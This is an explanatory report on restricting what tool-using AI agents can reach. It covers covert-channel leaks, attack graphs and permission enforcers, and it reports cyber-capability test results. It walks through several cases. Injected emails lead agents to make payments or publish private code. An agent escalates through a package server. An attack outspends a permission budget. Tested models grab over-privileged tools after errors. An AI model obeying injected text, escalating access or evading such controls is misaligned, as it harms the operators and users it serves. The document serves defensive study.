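The routine that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler a licence to write in its own directory. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in that directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. The underlying problem was that the compiler could not indicate, for each file it opened, whether it was using the user's authority or its own.

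Hardy's solution was a "capability" in the older sense of the word, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user hands the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler has its own ticket for the statistics. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot make the compiler write there. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the same contrast with two Unix commands. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, so `cp` needs access to any file the user might name. `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` makes the same copy, but the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which could do the job with access to nothing else.

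An agent that reads strangers' mail while holding its operator's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent presents valid credentials to the payment service, which can verify the caller but cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

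Tickets would help, since the first agent could hold and pass on only a ticket for reading, but they do not prevent the confusion itself. At Tymshare, a programmer could write into the compiler's code which ticket goes with which file, whereas an agent decides this during the run, after reading the stranger's text, and may use a ticket for the wrong purpose. An analyst should therefore treat every ticket an agent holds as available for any use.

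### Confinement

Reach includes what an agent can disclose as well as what it can change. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program sent nothing back to its owner. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike poor work, which shows in the program's output.

Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as saving the data in a file for the program's owner to collect, but others are strange. The program can encode data in the bill for its services. It can also use file locks. If the system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, a program with permission only to read can hold the file open to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. An accomplice reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. With three such files, two of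 them serving as clocks, the program can send a steady stream of bits. It can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, and the accomplice can decode the message from the machine's speed.

A program that keeps no memory between runs and calls no other program avoids the simpler leaks, but it has few uses. Lampson's more practical rule is that if a confined program calls another program that the customer does not trust, the second program must also be confined. OpenAI's shared package service, where agents left one another notes, broke this rule. Long-term memory poses a similar risk for agents. In Schneider's example, a summary from one user's session on Tuesday becomes another user's context on Friday.

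The customer has to determine what goes into channels such as the bill, and the system has to make the program comply, if necessary by slowing it down. The performance loss can be large. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote a 1975 reply by Lipner, who thought that closing the covert channel would impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

Lampson also suggested the less demanding approach of limiting how much a channel can carry, which suits agents well. If the invoice agent attaches a note to each payment that the supplier can see, free text could contain a competitor's prices, whereas a choice among eight standard notes carries only three bits. Twenty payments a day would then carry sixty bits, about enough for one random nine-character password. Whether an operator can accept that depends on what else the agent can read.

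### Drawing the graph

Security engineers have long used attack graphs to trace how an intruder could get from one machine to the next. *SPEAR* (2025) defines an attack graph whose links are either network connections or attack links, which exist only when an attack's preconditions hold. An attack link can start from several nodes at once, so it can represent an attack that needs, for example, both a password and a position inside the network. *ATAG* (2025) applies attack graphs to applications made of AI agents, where the result of each step supplies a precondition for the next. By contrast, one impact measure in *SoK* (2025) counts only the resources a program can reach in a permission graph, so it leaves out flaws.

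An operator can combine these ideas into a procedure for working out an agent's reach.

1. List the resources that matter, including other agents, shared services and people who act on the agent's output.
2. Draw a link for every permission the agent holds.
3. Draw a link wherever another program or person acts on something the agent can change. Omit it only if known, fixed behaviour blocks the effect.
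4. Draw a further link across every barrier, to stand for a flaw in it, and note what skill an agent would need to find and exploit one.
5. Choose a level of capability. Starting from the agent, mark everything it can get to by the ordinary links and by the flaw links within its skill. Add any passwords or permissions it would pick up on the way, and repeat until nothing new appears.

The last step always finishes because the list of things to gain is finite. The 1976 theorem does not prevent this, because the analyst never removes anything the agent has gained and uses a single node to represent all the accounts the agent might create, much as Harrison and colleagues merge newly created objects in their solvable case. Both simplifications can overstate the agent's reach but cannot understate it.

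An agent's reach grows with its capability. R(c) is the reach of an agent with capability c. If a second agent with capability d can do everything the first can, it has all the first agent's links and perhaps more, so R(c) ⊆ R(d). A higher overall test score does not guarantee this, because an agent may improve at attacking websites and get no better, or even worse, at attacking operating systems.

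Step 3 becomes laborious in a company with many agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) organises it with arrows, which can run from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read. If two agents can exchange messages, Parisel allows arrows in both directions, because even a one-way instruction brings back results, which may contain an injection. The analysis also identifies gatekeepers, agents that cannot read sensitive data themselves but can approve somebody else's access to it.

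Parisel then scores each pair of actions by how far apart their resources are in the company's hierarchy. A pair scores 1/2 if its resources share only the company as a whole, 1/8 if they share a department but not a team, and 1/32 if they share a team. Parisel multiplies the score by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitive material. An arrow between two agents stays in the graph only if their highest score meets a threshold the company chooses.

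Removing low-scoring arrows is a reasonable way to decide what to examine first. But the remaining graph is no longer an upper bound on reach, because an attack can pass through two agents in the same team. An upper bound requires a threshold of zero, which keeps every arrow.

### An invoice agent at two levels of capability

This example returns to the invoice agent, with some invented details. The agent is allowed to read the invoice folder and the order database, add lines to the payment list, and download code packages from an internal server. The clerk checks payments above £500 against the order database and releases up to ten smaller ones a day without reading them. The payment software pays only into the bank account listed for each supplier in the database.

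The package server collects new packages from the internet every night. It does not forward requests from inside the company, because the name of a requested package could carry data out. A build machine, on which the company assembles its own software, installs packages from that server and runs them. It also stores a password that gives write access to the order database.

We can compare an agent that uses its tools competently but cannot find new software flaws with one that can find and exploit an unknown flaw in the package server.

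| Resource | Agent that cannot find new flaws | Agent that can take over the package server |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read | Read |
| Order database | Read | Read and alter |
| Payment list | Add lines | Add lines |
| Bank payments | Ten a day of up to £500, to suppliers' recorded accounts | Any amount the clerk finds plausible, to any account |
| Package server | Download | Control |
| Build machine | Nothing | Run any code |
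| Internet | Nothing | Send and receive |

Both agents have the same permissions, and the stronger one needs only one flaw. Once it controls the package server, it can plant a malicious package, which the build machine installs as usual. The stored password then gives it access to the order database, and a false order with a new bank account passes the checks made by both the payment software and the clerk.

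A test of hacking skill is therefore relevant to whether an agent should have permission to process invoices. The agent's skill determines which column applies, and a list of its permissions would not reveal the difference. The graph also shows possible repairs that leave those permissions unchanged. For example, if the build machine accepted only packages that an engineer had signed on a separate computer, the stronger agent could still take over the package server and leak prices to the internet, but it would need a second flaw to divert payments.

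### Granting access anyway

Even if an operator must assume that an agent will do the worst thing open to it, the operator can still grant access whose worst outcome is tolerable. Refusing all access would be necessary only if the aim were to prevent every harmful act. A shop gives a new cashier a till with £200 in it because it can afford to lose £200. An operator can also often make the worst outcome less harmful without making the agent less useful.

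*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that a grant specify the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry date, whether the agent may pass the grant on, and any required approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let agents hold standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse.

In the invoice example, the weaker agent can make at most £5,000 a day in payments that the clerk doesn't read, all to existing suppliers, who would probably return the money. If an accountant compares the bank statement with the orders every Friday, the company risks £25,000 over a working week. The stronger agent can get round the clerk. If the bank refuses to pay out more than £20,000 a day from that account, the company risks £100,000 over a working week and may never recover it. A company might well accept the first risk but refuse the second.

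This answers the objection much better for money than for information. Nobody can set a daily limit on the damage from a leaked price list, or reverse it the way a bank can reverse a payment. Some useful jobs, such as administering the company's whole network, also have a worst case that no limit makes tolerable. For those, the operator has to refuse access or rely partly on evidence of how the agent tends to behave, which is weaker assurance.

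### Layers that fail together

Unknown flaws are harder to deal with because an analyst cannot list them, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The procedure partly addresses this by drawing a flaw link across every barrier, whether or not anyone knows of a flaw there. It still misses routes the analyst has not thought of, just as most people would not have thought of the file locks.

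Several layers of defence help with routes missing from the threat model, because an agent that slips past one layer may be stopped by another. Schneider suggests giving each layer a bypass rate, and gives the examples of a classifier that blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail that blocks about 70%. Multiplying their bypass rates, 15% and 30%, gives the share of attacks that get through both (4.5%) only if getting past the classifier doesn't change an attack's chance of getting past the guardrail. If every attack that gets past the classifier also gets past the guardrail, 15% get through. The two rates alone are compatible with any figure from zero to 15%.

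The error can be far larger with more layers. Suppose three layers each fail on 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If half of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 200 attempts, which is 5,000 times as often. Statistical bounds on each layer's failure rate do not help, because they don't measure how often the failures coincide.

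In the invoice example, the software's rule about bank accounts and the clerk's check, though they look like separate layers, both depend on the order database, so an agent that can alter the database defeats both. Miller calls the things a component depends on its reliance set, and points out that anything in every component's reliance set is a central point of failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, remark in general terms that shared models and infrastructure can cause correlated failures, but give no measured rates. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent is an obvious candidate for such failures, since a text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

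The agent's skill is also a common cause of failure. A model that is better at finding flaws is more likely to get through each software barrier on the route, so the failure rates an operator measured with last year's model may all be too low.

An analyst can look for shared dependencies by taking each node of the graph in turn, assuming the agent controls it, and noting which layers fail. In the example, control of the order database removes two layers but leaves the bank's daily limit, which the bank enforces on its own systems. The company could add another layer by phoning the supplier about any change of bank account, provided that the phone number does not come from the order database.

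## Writing and enforcing permissions for a task

After mapping what an agent could reach, an operator has to decide what the agent may do on a particular task and enforce that decision. The systems described here enforce it with ordinary software that stands between the agent and the things it acts on. The operator has to choose what that software inspects, who writes its rules, which combinations of permissions to rule out, and how long each grant should last.

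### Tool calls, resources and web requests

Most agents affect the outside world only by calling tools, and each tool call has a name and arguments that software can check against a rule. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) builds policies from such rules. One rule might allow `read_emails` only for the 20 most recent messages, and another might allow `send_slack_msg` only to Alice. The software blocks any call that no rule allows, so an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger fails even if the agent tries to follow it.

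Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, with little loss of usefulness. The method suits agents whose tools each do one recognisable thing much better than agents with a command line, a single tool that can do almost anything. A rule that allowed `ping` with any address would have permitted the leak from Claude Code described earlier. The check also does not prevent misuse of an allowed call, since the message to Alice can contain anything.

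Rules about tools also have to repeat the same limit for every tool that uses the same data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead. An application arranges its resources in a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and a permission pairs a place in the tree with an action. Permission to read June 2026 covers every day in June, whichever tool or web page the agent uses. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which resources the call needs. Another function subtracts what the user has granted, and the call goes ahead only if nothing remains. If an agent has permission to read June and asks to read June and July, July remains and the software refuses the call.

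The guarantee holds only if those two functions are correct. If the calendar's function reports that a call reads January when it also reads into February, AC4A will allow the call. Sharma and Grossman write that the check is sound as long as the subtraction never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a subtraction that always returned nothing would satisfy it, and the check would then approve every call. For the check to be sound, the subtraction must return at least everything the grants don't cover.

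On web pages, AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission to read or use. Any element missing from the configuration file stays visible, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. A page redesign can also make the file out of date, and Sharma and Grossman consider the need to keep it current the system's main practical weakness. They demonstrated AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. It blocked the forbidden requests they deliberately triggered, but they ran no benchmark, so nobody knows how often it would wrongly refuse or allow something in ordinary use. AC4A covers agents that call an application's functions or use its web pages, but not agents that work through a command line.

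*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) restricts browser agents by checking the requests that the browser sends to websites. In a preliminary experiment, an agent that was forbidden to open a certain site directly reached it by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result. With ceLLMate, a website publishes a list of which requests mean "view cart" or "place order", and a browser extension allows only what the policy permits. A policy can include a condition, such as a total below $50. It may also need to limit the number of orders, since an agent could otherwise check out two carts at $49 each.

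To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues took 12 attacks on GitLab from an existing benchmark, such as deleting a project, and wrote scripts that carried them out directly, as if the attacker already had full control of the agent. The extension blocked all 12 and made a series of page loads 7% to 15% slower. The test was demanding, but every attack required an action that the policy forbade. An agent could still do harm through a permitted action, such as posting a harmful comment on an issue. The extension also cannot interpret WebSockets, the live connections that many sites use for updates, and if a site's list omits an action, only the agent's ordinary protections apply.

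### What a monitor can enforce by watching

All three systems judge actions without tracking why the agent took them or where the data in them came from. The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that this kind of monitoring has a limit. His monitor observes only a program's steps, one at a time, and can stop the program before a step takes effect.

Schneider proved that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, roughly a rule that some bad thing never happens. Software must be able to judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it, and every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step. If P(σ) means that run σ obeys the rule, the conditions on timing are:

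- if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every continuation σ;
- if P(σ) is false, then P is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

The rule "Send no mail after opening the order database" meets these conditions, and the monitor needs to record only whether the agent has opened the database. "Every supplier eventually gets a reply" does not meet them, because a reply could always come later.

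The rule "The agent's mail reveals nothing about other suppliers' prices" fails for a different reason. Suppose the invoice agent tells a supplier that its quote was not the lowest. Whether this reveals anything depends on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different, and a single run cannot show that. An operator who wants to protect prices can use the stricter rule about mail and the database, but that rule also blocks harmless messages. Otherwise, the software enforcing the rule needs more information than the agent's latest step.

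### Following the data

Schneider's limit does not apply to software that analyses a program before it runs, but an agent normally has no program to analyse. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), provides one by having the model first write code that would complete the user's task. Software can then examine how control and data move through that code.

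If the model fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, an injection cannot add a step, but it can still corrupt the data a step handles. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for practitioners, gives the example of an agent that fetches a company report from the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. A hostile report cannot change the plan, but it can put a phishing message into the summary. Tracking where data came from addresses this, because a rule can then forbid sending text from an untrusted page. The approach needs tools whose actions have clear meanings, so it does not suit browser agents that only click and type. It is also awkward for tasks whose steps the agent discovers by reading.

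Christodorescu and colleagues put FIDES, a Microsoft system, in the same family, but *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that still chooses its tool calls one at a time. FIDES gives data one label for whether it came from a trusted source and another for who may read it. When the agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. Before each consequential call, software checks the labels against the policy.

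A single untrusted email would soon make the agent useless under this scheme, because everything it did afterwards would carry the untrusted label. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable. The model receives only the variable's name, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the task requires a fact from the text, a second model that has no tools reads the variable and answers in a fixed format. In the invoice case, that format could allow only a number for the amount, which would exclude a sentence about a new bank account, although the number could still be false.

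With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With its checks running, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. The extra mechanisms reduced performance by 6.3% when the checks were off. FIDES formally guarantees safety properties and a limited form of secrecy. The secrecy covers data the agent passes along, but not what an observer could infer from its choice of actions. Costa and colleagues judge this sufficient against most practical injections. FIDES fits poorly when the next step depends on free text from an untrusted source. For example, an agent told to complete today's items in a shared to-do list has to read the items and act on them, and a fixed format cannot cover every task they might contain.

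### Who writes the policy

AC4A and ceLLMate rely on the people who build tools and websites to describe what each operation does, since they know best. The people who configure agents seldom set limits. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared any permission boundaries, compared with 33% of the files that control automated GitHub workflows. The estimate is rough because it relies on a fragile parser and 31 confirmed cases, but an error large enough to close that gap seems unlikely.

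An administrator knows which losses the company could not tolerate but not what a user will ask for this afternoon. Users know what they need, but few can write a policy. In AC4A, a user can type a request, such as to grant access to July's calendar, and a model turns it into a formal permission for the user to review. In Progent, a model writes the policy directly from the task.

In one of its examples, the user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may then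 propose permission to send mail.

Before any update takes effect, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new policies. A narrower policy applies automatically, but a wider one needs approval. An update that removes one permission and adds another must also count as wider, or an attacker could swap a useless permission for a useful one. Injected text therefore cannot widen the policy unless the approver agrees. However, the solver can detect only that a policy is wider, not whether there is a good reason for the change. Requests for permission to post to Slack and to forward the inbox both reach the approver as changes prompted by the contents of an email.

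Inferred policies can allow too much or too little. Meng and colleagues tested models on an easier job, selecting from policies that people have already written. They gave three models 209 tasks on shopping, travel and programming sites, and each model chose exactly the right set of policies in at least 94% of the tasks for each type of site. In 32 shopping tasks where a policy also needed a value, such as a spending limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time.

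In some mistakes, the model granted too much. When asked to create a GitHub repository, for example, it could add permissions for actions the task did not need. In others, it granted too little. When a user asked to create a board on a fashion site and then rename it, the model allowed only the creation. In one case it did both, when a user wanted to add a sofa costing less than $300 to a wishlist and the model granted permission to add it to the shopping cart but not to the wishlist.

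Users soon notice a missing permission but may never notice an unnecessary one, as Saltzer and Schroeder's case for fail-safe defaults implies. Tests of such a system should therefore count these two errors separately instead of combining them in a single accuracy figure. ceLLMate shows the user the selected policies before the agent starts, which helps if the user reads them.

Sharma and Grossman offer four ways to handle a refused request. The agent can ask the user for the permission, look for a way round the obstacle, or have a model draft the permission for the user to approve. In the fourth, which they call YOLO, a model grants whatever permissions the agent turns out to need. They describe this option as "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves.

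A reasonable arrangement divides the work of setting permissions by expertise. Developers describe the operations, administrators set limits that no request can override, a model selects permissions within those limits, and the user approves any later expansion of those permissions.

### Combinations to forbid

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. In May 2025, Milanta and Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs reported that an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. Reading public text, reading private code and posting in public are all ordinary tasks for a coding assistant.

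Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, addresses such cases. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, adopt it as a ceiling, meaning a combination that an agent may never hold whatever its task. Within a single session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it takes in untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

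By this rule the invoice agent should not run unsupervised, because it reads PDFs from strangers, can look up competitors' prices, and adds lines to a list that leads to payments. The company could have a separate model read the PDFs, with no access to anything else, and pass on only an order number and an amount. The agent that uses the database and the payment list would never read a supplier's text.

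The rule has to count what an agent has already read as well as what it can read now. When an agent gives up permission to read a private repository, the code it has read remains in its context. If the software considered only current permissions, the agent could read the code, give up the permission, then ask to post publicly while holding only two of the three properties. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make the properties sticky, so each one stays with the session until the system discards the agent's context. The agent cannot start a new session to clear its record, and any agents it delegates work to inherit that record.

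With sticky properties, the Rule of Two is the kind of policy that Schneider showed a monitor can enforce. The monitor needs to store only three facts about the session, and a violation occurs at a definite step. But the rule is cruder than the labels in FIDES. It counts a repository that the agent could have read but never opened, and it blocks legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public project, which need an exception from the owner. It also misses data that the agent hands to an unrelated program, or that survives in a long-term memory the system fails to clear.

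### Broad grants and repeated requests

Even within a ceiling on permissions, an operator has to decide how much to grant at the start. A common way to connect a coding assistant to GitHub gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, for every repository its user can access. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues. But with a narrower grant, it has to ask for more permissions whenever the work changes.

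Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Hughes's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published on Anthropic's engineering blog in March 2026 and cited by Parkinson and colleagues. This figure alone does not show that anybody approved carelessly, though it is often taken as a sign of approval fatigue. If the approved requests were harmless, approving them was correct. Evidence of fatigue would have to measure how often people approve requests they should refuse. The figure does show a heavy burden on users, who answered about fourteen prompts for every one they did not approve. Better software can reduce the number of interruptions. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

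Broad grants matter more because some models often use tools with excessive permissions when more modest ones would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three had modest permissions, and three had excessive ones, such as the power to write directly to a company's database and bypass its checks. Six of the eleven models used an excessive tool in more than 30% of the tasks before they had tried all the modest ones. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

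Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since the tasks were not harmful. Training models specifically on which tool to choose worked better, and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

The main result depends heavily on the test's design, in which the modest tools first returned a temporary error. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the tasks on eight models. When nothing failed, two of the Qwen models used an excessive tool in 8% and 6% of tasks. When the modest tools failed first, the same models used one too early in 57% and 63%. The main result therefore reflects how a model reacts to an obstacle more than what it initially prefers. The May incidents at OpenAI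 also began with an obstacle.

In another respect the original measure is too lenient. Using an excessive tool no longer counts as a violation once the agent has tried every modest tool, even though a second attempt at any of them would have succeeded. By Yang and colleagues' definition, Kimi K2.5 broke the rule in 18% of tasks, but it used an excessive tool at some point in 87%.

The researchers did the rerun mainly to test whether telling the model how powerful each tool is helps. They added a note to each description giving a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10, but enforced nothing. On Qwen3.5-397B, premature use of excessive tools fell by 19 percentage points, but use after all the modest tools had failed rose by 15, so the notes mostly delayed the choice. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked much better, raising the share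 of tasks that this model completed without an excessive tool from 19% to 51%.

A model that avoids excessive privileges can also leave work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a tool with excessive privileges too early, but without the notes or the instruction it completed only 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each lower-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. An operator may well prefer this to a model that uses administrator's rights unnecessarily, but a test that measured only privilege would give the model a nearly perfect score despite the unfinished tasks.

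### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose elastic least privilege, a compromise between granting broad permissions once and requesting them constantly. An agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. It can obtain more without asking anyone, but never beyond a limit that its owner sets in advance. Software called the issuer supplies each extra permission as a lease that expires, and deducts from a budget for as long as the agent holds it. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission uses and can return a permission early. When the budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.

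The price depends on how powerful a permission is and how close the session is to a forbidden combination. Permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3, and to administer, which means changing settings or other people's access, 9. If p is the proportion of the forbidden combination already present in the session, then

cost per minute = 1/(1 − p) × the sum of (weight × repeat factor) over the extra permissions held.

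Under the Rule of Two, a session with one of the three properties has a multiplier of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and a session with two has a multiplier of 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third property, because the multiplier would be infinite. The repeat factor starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, whether or not the issuer granted it. The effect of a request on later prices halves every 30 minutes.

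The example concerns a coding assistant whose user maintains one public repository, contributes to another and owns 48 private ones. Its baseline permissions let it read issues in the public repositories, so every session already contains untrusted input. The budget holds at most 600 units and gains 5 a minute. A lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

At minute 40, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build in the public repository. The assistant requests permission to read the code. After six minutes it has found the fault and requests permission to write, and six minutes later it returns both permissions.

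| Minutes | Extra permissions | Multiplier | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 3 | 3 × (1 + 3 × 1.22) ≈ 14 |

Writing to a public repository lets the agent communicate externally, so the multiplier doubles and even the read permission uses more units per minute. The job uses about 93 units. Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions promptly, since holding both from the start but returning them after the same twelve minutes would have used 144.

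At minute 90, while summarising issues in the other public repository, the assistant reads one that tells it to gather the user's private code and post it publicly. Two minutes later it starts asking for access to the private repositories, one each minute. These contain sensitive data, so the multiplier is 3, and the repeat factor rises from 1.16 to 2.97. By the eighth repository the assistant is using 49 units of budget a minute. The issuer refuses the ninth because the remaining budget could not support it for ten minutes. The owner then receives one request, which grows to cover 22 private repositories, although the task is only to summarise issues. Just after minute 110 the budget runs out, and the assistant loses access to all eight repositories.

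The ceiling prevented the theft. The assistant tried to publish at minute 96 and again at minute 125, after it had lost access to the private code, and the issuer refused both times because the session still carried sensitive data. The budget did not prevent the theft, since copying a repository can take seconds and the assistant had access to each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes.

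A cleverer attack could read more within the same budget. Suppose the assistant copied each repository in ten seconds and returned the permission before requesting the next. By the proposal's formulas, it could read all 48 in eight minutes for about 160 units. The budget would cover every request, so the owner would receive no warning. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits exposure rather than harm, and recommend that any permission whose misuse is irreversible should fall under the ceiling or require approval each time.

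Elastic least privilege is a proposal whose practical value is untested. The example comes from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea. The experiment with labelled tools tested only visible prices, which were fixed notes that did not change with what the agent already held. No one has yet tested agents under the budget, the leases and the ceiling together. An injected agent could also drain the budget to block legitimate work, or use the prices to find out which repositories are sensitive.

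The proposal's most demanding assumption is that every route an agent can use to act passes through the issuer. Passwords stored inside a tool break that assumption, as does any indirect route missing from the operator's reach graph. An issuer at OpenAI would have charged agents for installing packages but not for leaving one another messages.

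## Measuring what an agent could do with its access

An operator working out an agent's reach has to make assumptions about its skill, such as whether it can find an unknown flaw in a package server. Dangerous-capability tests provide evidence about this. Testers tell a model to do something harmful in an artificial setting, give it as much help as they can, and record how far it gets.

### From a feared outcome to a score

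According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), testers usually begin by assessing how an AI system could cause harm and then designing proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which offers practical advice with examples from hacking, also starts by connecting the test to a threat model.

AISI wanted to know whether a model could take over a company's network by itself, so it built a cyber range, a simulated network for the model to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an attack on this range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

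AISI had earlier relied on capture-the-flag exercises, some of them adapted from public ones. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes these as unrealistic, limited in complexity and poor at representing defensive monitoring. They also test each skill separately, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. An agent with a 96% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no retries, would finish the whole chain only 27% of the time (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). Real agents can retry a failed step, but long attacks are still harder than their individual steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level exercises and was the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

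The testers next decide which tools and how much computation to give the agent. The tools usually include a command line, and AISI runs the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. Testers limit computation by setting a number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for its easier exercises, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for each attempt on the range.

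Testers often switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because a capable model might score low with them on. Some users also get fewer safeguards in practice. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI offers approved security specialists a version of the model that refuses less, though OpenAI still monitors them.

The score can be the number of steps completed or the share of attempts that reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's overall average of 16. The average of 22 therefore does not describe a typical attempt well. The three completions matter most to an operator worried about a takeover.

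Finally, the testers state what conclusions the score supports. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success shows the model can do at least that much, but that it is unclear how far the result carries over to a different setting. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack company networks that were small, weakly defended and already accessible to it, three conditions that matched the test range.

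A failure shows much less about an agent's abilities than a success does. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers there. AISI could therefore infer almost nothing from the score about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

### Later results on The Last Ones

A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The first checkpoint and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance may account for part of the difference between 3 and 6.

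The token budget also affects these figures. The models kept making progress as AISI let them use more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. AISI expects a larger budget would have raised the model's score.

An attacker can also try again, so a checkpoint that scores 3 out of 10 may still be likely to succeed at least once. If the first checkpoint's true success rate was 30% and attempts were independent, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

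### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

AISI deliberately left a route for the attacker in The Last Ones. It left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find a weakness that the designers had missed. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

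| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's title refer to the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra, which cost about $50.

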